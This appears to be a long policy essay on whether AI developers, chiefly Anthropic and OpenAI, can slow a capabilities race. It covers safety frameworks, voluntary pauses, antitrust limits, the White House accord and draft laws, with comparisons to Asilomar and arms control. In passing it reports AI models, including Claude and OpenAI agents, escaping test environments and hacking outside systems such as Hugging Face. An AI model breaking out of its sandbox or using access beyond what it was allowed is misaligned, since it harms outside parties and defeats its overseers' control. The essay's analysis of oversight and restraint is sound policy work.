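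The old policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, defined as the higher one was. A model reaches it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

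In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the new threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what current models had done. Five days earlier, METR had reported a doubling in speed relative to 2024 and 2025, which is a different period from the one in Anthropic's definition.

Reaching the threshold triggered very little under version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has to pursue the relevant non-binding goals in its roadmap. The "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic can also change the rules at any time, and it lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026. Within three weeks of the filing, the company announced a delay to its next model and a waiting period,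 but version 3.0 required neither.

### Time and money given up

In October 2026 Amodei published a list of choices that he says were very costly to Anthropic. One concerns Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he says Anthropic had trained such a model by February but did not release it to the public until June. Until then, it gave the model only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control.

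Outsiders can confirm part of the Mythos account. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, describe the release to selected partners, which their outlet, Axios, had reported in April. This coverage accounts for about two of the four months. The February date comes from Amodei, and nobody outside the company has published an estimate of the lost revenue.

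Holding back a release also does not necessarily slow the race. A company's own researchers can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so the company may lose sales but develop new models just as quickly. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for each new model that "advances the frontier" is meant to address this problem, but only people inside the company can see whether it follows the rule.

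Anthropic slowed some research after its July disclosure that Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models with the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Mills and Sabin note that the company had previously argued it had no immediate need to pause if its safeguards were followed. By 1 September, it had resumed most of the training.

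OpenAI made similar sacrifices after its agents hacked Hugging Face. It committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and later paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

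These pauses show that companies in a race can stop for a few weeks. They are weak evidence of a race to the top, because each followed an embarrassing incident, and a company with no interest in setting an example might also have paused to protect its reputation.

Anthropic's later delay is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

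Pausing pretraining is also the hardest sacrifice to verify. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would expose such a trick. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be truthful, since it had just become a public company and could face lawsuits for misleading investors. Its share sale had raised $81 billion 11 days earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

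Even if the delay is real, it may not set Anthropic back much. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a third commenter thinks OpenAI lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic could wait without falling behind its closest rival. Lifland projects that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

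### What rivals copied

Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of imitation. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have since done so. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

Competition is only one possible reason why rivals published safety policies. The British government had asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised governments they would publish such policies. California, New York and the European Union now ask for them too, so a company that publishes one today may just be complying with the rules. The only published evidence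 that losing recruits or customers changed a rival's mind is Amodei's own account of what his recruits told other companies.

Anthropic's example may still have influenced rivals through the law, which removes their choice rather than making them want to compete on safety. Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped shape these rules, as do Williams and Freund. Amodei says Anthropic also supported California's law, SB 53, when AI regulation was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

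Publishing a framework takes little effort. Anthropic says some companies have adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own. That would be better evidence than a published framework, because such filters are expensive to run. Anthropic doesn't name the companies or say why they adopted the filters.

On outside investigations, some of the influence ran from OpenAI to Anthropic. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, but OpenAI was the first to let METR investigate a major incident from inside the company, after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then arranged for METR to review Anthropic's own incidents, and on 12 September it promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators. Public alarm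 explains this sequence at least as well as a race to the top does.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has employee-like access and will publish its results. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, which is good evidence that it can say unwelcome things. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of its research. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

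Even if other developers clearly copied Anthropic's safety policies, that would not show that the world is safer with Anthropic in it. Its founders came from OpenAI and, had they stayed, might have pressed for similar policies there. OpenAI would also have had one fewer strong rival to keep up with. But governments might have written weaker laws if no developer had shown that a safety framework was workable.

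### The warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about security months before the company's agents went out of control. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of the account. In emails that the *Times* saw, the employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

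Independent researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages, and others that would let them reach its code and users' chats. They say the company ignored their reports at first.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns and acts at once when researchers report a flaw. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, also reports that he admitted OpenAI needs to improve faster and said it has slowed some of its AI development.

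The executives' answer is unusually direct evidence that a release date can outweigh a safety concern. Documents record the answer, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on employees' accounts. Competition may not fully explain what happened, though. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that staff had complained about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when commercial competition was much less intense.

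Three years of Anthropic's example had evidently not been enough to prevent this. Anthropic took greater care, but its models, like those of Google and Meta, have also escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. 杨 reports that OpenAI has had the most incidents and some of the most troubling ones. That comparison depends on how thoroughly each company searches for its own failures, because a company that looks harder will find more.

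### The case against Anthropic

Amodei's list of sacrifices was a reply to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies in the interest of AI safety. Calvin had listed nine things that he thought were inconsistent with Anthropic's public warnings. They included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, the dropped pledge to pause, and a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's hacking on a badly configured test rather than on misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

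According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the computing deals and automated research are ordinary business that predates the call for pacing. Amodei defends the policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepts that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making the choices on Amodei's own list. But he thinks other considerations forced several of those choices, sometimes in ways the public can't see, which would make them weak evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices.

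Anthropic's account of its critics is not always reliable. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei told a television interviewer that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. According to So8res, Coxon rejected this description almost immediately.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the abandoned pause pledge. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

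Twelve days later, Amodei did not concede the point but wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes and that its record "validates the overall strategy". His claim and the statement could both be true, because he argues that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, while the signatories judge whether Anthropic is safe at all.

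## Attempts at joint restraint

Individual companies have paused for a few weeks, but a company that waits much longer risks losing its place to a rival. A longer slowdown therefore requires rivals to slow down together, or a government to make them. Scientists and governments have restrained other dangerous technologies in this way, with mixed success.

### Biologists halt some of their own experiments

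In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Most other work with recombinant DNA continued.

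The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that experiments they judged riskier would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed them over the following years, as experience gave little support to the original fears.

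The moratorium delayed a few experiments by months and made biologists more careful for years. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere observed it, although many disliked it. They had little to gain by cheating, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and nobody could publish a forbidden experiment without admitting to it.

Compliance became harder once products were close. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a rival group to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The public learned of it only months later. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, and the biotechnology company Genentech had been founded in 1976.

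### Nuclear rivals limit what they can count

The United States and the Soviet Union could not rely on each other's honesty, so they mostly limited things they could see. In 1972 they agreed to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and in a separate treaty they limited missile defences. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar that the Soviet Union was building at a site in Siberia where the treaty on defences did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach six years later and dismantled the radar.

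Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and both countries fitted more warheads to each missile during the freeze. Similarly, the two governments banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space in 1963 but could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so testing moved underground. They did not accept inspectors at each other's missile bases until 1987. Over the next few years, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles as inspectors watched.

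The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections, and it fared much worse than that year's freeze on launchers. The freeze slowed one part of the arms race, and anyone with a satellite could confirm it. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which used the new genetic methods. For years Western governments could only suspect the violation.

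### Where AI differs

When Berg wrote his letter, no company sold anything made with recombinant DNA, so scientists who waited would lose a few months of work and perhaps a discovery. Missiles earn no revenue, and a freeze can save a government money. AI companies, by contrast, need better models to keep their customers and to pay for the computers they have already ordered.

The main Cold War agreements needed only two governments, but a limit on frontier AI would have to bind at least four American companies and their Chinese rivals. That is still far fewer than the laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974, because training the best models takes huge computing centres, though better algorithms will let smaller groups catch up.

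The biggest difference is that compliance is harder to check in AI. Inspectors can find a large computing centre, but from outside, one that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers. Inventories don't reveal that a model has been stolen or copied, because the original stays in place. Frontier developers also publish much less than biologists did in 1974, so the prospect of having to disclose a violation in a paper does little to deter them. AI researchers also don't agree on how to recognise a model that is too dangerous to build, whereas Berg could describe the forbidden experiments in a sentence or two.

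### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to step in if the companies refused. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

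Events during those six months support this. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he was describing existing plans. An outsider who checked only whether OpenAI was training a successor to GPT-4 could have wrongly concluded that it was complying with the letter.

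The letter may have done more to encourage safety measures than to slow development. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House to let outsiders test their models before release, and in November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians, and nobody can separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

Three years later, on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta called for restraint in a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They argued that AI research might soon run largely by itself and outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. As the newsletter The AI Daily Brief points out, they signed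 as individuals, so the letter did not commit any company to anything.

Their request was much narrower than the one in 2023. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This avoids the objection that no company will stop first, and it addresses the verification problem that kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The letter therefore could not have changed the pace of AI development directly. Its visible effect was on the debate, since Amodei borrowed its title for his September essay and linked to it.

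Anthropic had by then made a conditional offer. Felstead quotes an essay from its research institute, which expected the company to slow down or stop for a while if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. The institute wrote that a pause would work only if several well-funded laboratories in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and could check on one another. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. No such arrangement existed, so the offer required nothing of Anthropic, but it gave rivals a reason to believe that Anthropic might match their restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of expectation can move two firms from racing to pacing.

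### Four rivals agree in a day

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and that leaders of the other three largest American laboratories, including Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea within nine hours. The Hugging Face attack had happened recently. Martin adds that, days before Amodei's call, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic's head of alignment science had echoed the warning.

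Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators to check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

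Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps need partners. The four leaders had agreed on a direction but had named no speed, date or penalty. Martin reports that investors took them seriously enough that shares in AI companies fell the following week. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), however, neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

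There is little sign that the call itself slowed anyone down. Seventeen days later, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI launched products that Basu described as making AI "more persistent, capable and independent". METR continued its work at Anthropic into October and found models improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI did pause training its most capable models in September, but the attack by its own agents is at least as likely to be the reason as Amodei's essay. An outsider could attribute a slowdown to the call only if several companies slowed at about the same time, without accidents of their own, and let someone verify it.

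### Why the companies could not simply sign a deal

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", probably referring to antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but condemn a few types without hearing any justification. One of these is an agreement to limit output, and companies that pause together agree to stop making and selling new products.

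The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead uses the example of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Others then stop developing similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is hardly any risk, because there is no agreement. If they sign a contract to stop, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. Instead, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which is easier to defend but still allows one company's failed test to halt another's work.

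A pause among companies needs firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties to be credible, but all of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that bidding against each other on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow a lenient federal policy.

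Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by explaining which safety agreements they would tolerate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and some respondents have asked them to protect AI safety work. Congress could go further by requiring every developer to stop at a certain capability threshold, because companies would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption, which could become cover for ordinary price-fixing.

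Antitrust law prevented the September call from becoming a contract. Each company has always been legally free to slow down by itself, but the race with its competitors kept it from doing so.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, about a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, has published the text. The signatories promised four layers of control:

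- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for hacking, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

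The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Basu, two people who welcomed the accord interpreted it in opposite ways. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the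 president. Within a week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The wording is a bigger weakness than the missing penalties, because the auditor has to judge whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A weak safeguard would pass if it worked as designed. The regular meetings could produce a shared standard, but the companies would write it themselves.

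The accord was not meant to change the pace of AI development, and in Gan's simulation, audits without a speed limit lead companies to race harder. The accord could still make some companies more careful. Anthropic's evaluators are not evidence of this, because the company had already promised them on 12 September. A fairer test is whether Google, Meta and xAI appoint outside auditors, give them real access and let them publish criticism, as METR has published criticism of Anthropic.

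### The government stops a release

The US government already had a much stronger tool and had used it in June. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their best models before release for a voluntary review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

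Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports these events and adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Export-control law lets the department require a licence before sensitive technology reaches foreigners, including those inside the United States. A company that offers a model online worldwide may have no quick way to comply except to switch it off. The article concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, whatever the order calls it.

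The episode kept the models from customers for 19 days. It probably did little to slow research, since a company can keep using a withdrawn model internally. Whether it made companies more careful is harder to judge because the government has kept its review process secret. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell what makes a model fail or what a company must fix before it may sell the model again.

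The order to withdraw applied to one company and its rivals could keep selling, so this was not joint restraint. It does show that a government doesn't need years to gain the power to stop a model. A rule that applied the same power to every developer, with published criteria, would be much closer to what Amodei wants. Parekh notes that Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials don't make arbitrary and secretive decisions.

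### Two proposals for a law

Neither of the main American proposals is law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Amodei published his outline on 30 November. The description of the bill here comes from Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

| | Amodei's outline | Sanders-Casar bill |
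|---|---|---|
| Development of advanced AI | Continues more slowly | Pauses |
| Superintelligence | Allowed if safety and security keep up | Banned, along with systems that have listed "precursor" traits |
| Who enforces it | A qualified agency, or testers it licenses | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Using new models to build the next | Allowed after 60 to 90 days | Casar wants a separate ban on recursive self-improvement |

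Amodei's outline is best known for its waiting period, but it is stricter than that alone suggests. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, because a model can be stolen or go wrong before anyone sells it. They would also have to admit outside evaluators and disclose serious incidents. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train, and thinks it is the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that got the least attention.

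Amodei's outline and the bill would both let the government stop a model before it had hurt anyone. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, Amodei's outline lets development continue unless the agency objects, so the outcome depends on how well the agency can recognise danger. The bill would stop development of advanced AI whether or not an inspector could find fault with a particular model. That avoids the need to judge each model, but the ban has to define the systems it covers, and Reason objects in its headline that the bill's list of precursor traits would include AI that people already use. If so, the bill would go further than Plan S, which leaves existing models in use.

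OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards worked. According to Parekh, they proposed no waiting period, government role or enforcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that leaders of four companies asked for limits that day. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) take these appeals as a sign that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are building.

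The politics have become a little more favourable. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for 2027. But a bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The states can act without the federal government, and Amodei wants his principles to guide their laws too. So far, the only changes of pace tied to either proposal are Anthropic's own: the 14-day wait and the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model.

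### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. According to Fortune (August 2026), he argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open-source models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too onerous for any cheap generic drug to pass. It mainly objects to the power to block releases, which the government could use against models that anyone can download for free.

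Critics can point to a financial motive. Karpf notes that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion.

In reply, a post written from Anthropic's side and archived by The Code says the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and the tests Anthropic has proposed to the White House are more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones. Fortune replies differently in its headline, saying that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

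The exemptions answer the complaint about start-ups fairly well. They are less help to a large company that gives its models away, but an agency would have good reason to be stricter with such a company, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The waiting period works against the leaders, because it applies only to a model with much greater capabilities, and a follower could catch up while the leader waited. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to suggest it. The charge is therefore stronger against some parts of the plan than others, and legislators can consider the parts separately.

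### Washington and Beijing

Even a perfect American law would not bind China. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A White House fact sheet, which Amodei cites with approval, describes the channel as a hotline.

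The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such promise in any written statement from the talks.

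This is formally weaker than what the two countries had already agreed. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Bessent's version covers far more weapons, but neither side could easily hold the other to it.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The two governments can confirm that a hotline works by using it, although the public may never hear what they report. A promise to keep weapons under human control is nearly impossible to inspect, because a software update can change whether a drone needs a person's approval. Neither meeting produced a published limit on training, computing power or research, so there is no commitment on the pace of development to verify. As far as anyone can tell, the talks have not slowed AI in either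 country, and the hotline will make the two governments more careful only if they use it after an accident.

A hotline can still be a first step toward restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. But by then each could already detect the other's atmospheric tests, and the United States and China have not yet built a comparable way to monitor each other's AI development.

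Inspectors would most likely count chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills meant to slow or restrain China, including the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, that bill would require advanced chips to carry a means of verifying their location after export. Its sponsors wanted to catch smugglers, but inspectors could use the same feature to find undeclared computing centres. China would be very unlikely to accept chips that only Washington could locate, so a treaty would need a system that both governments could use, and American companies would have to let Beijing count their chips too.
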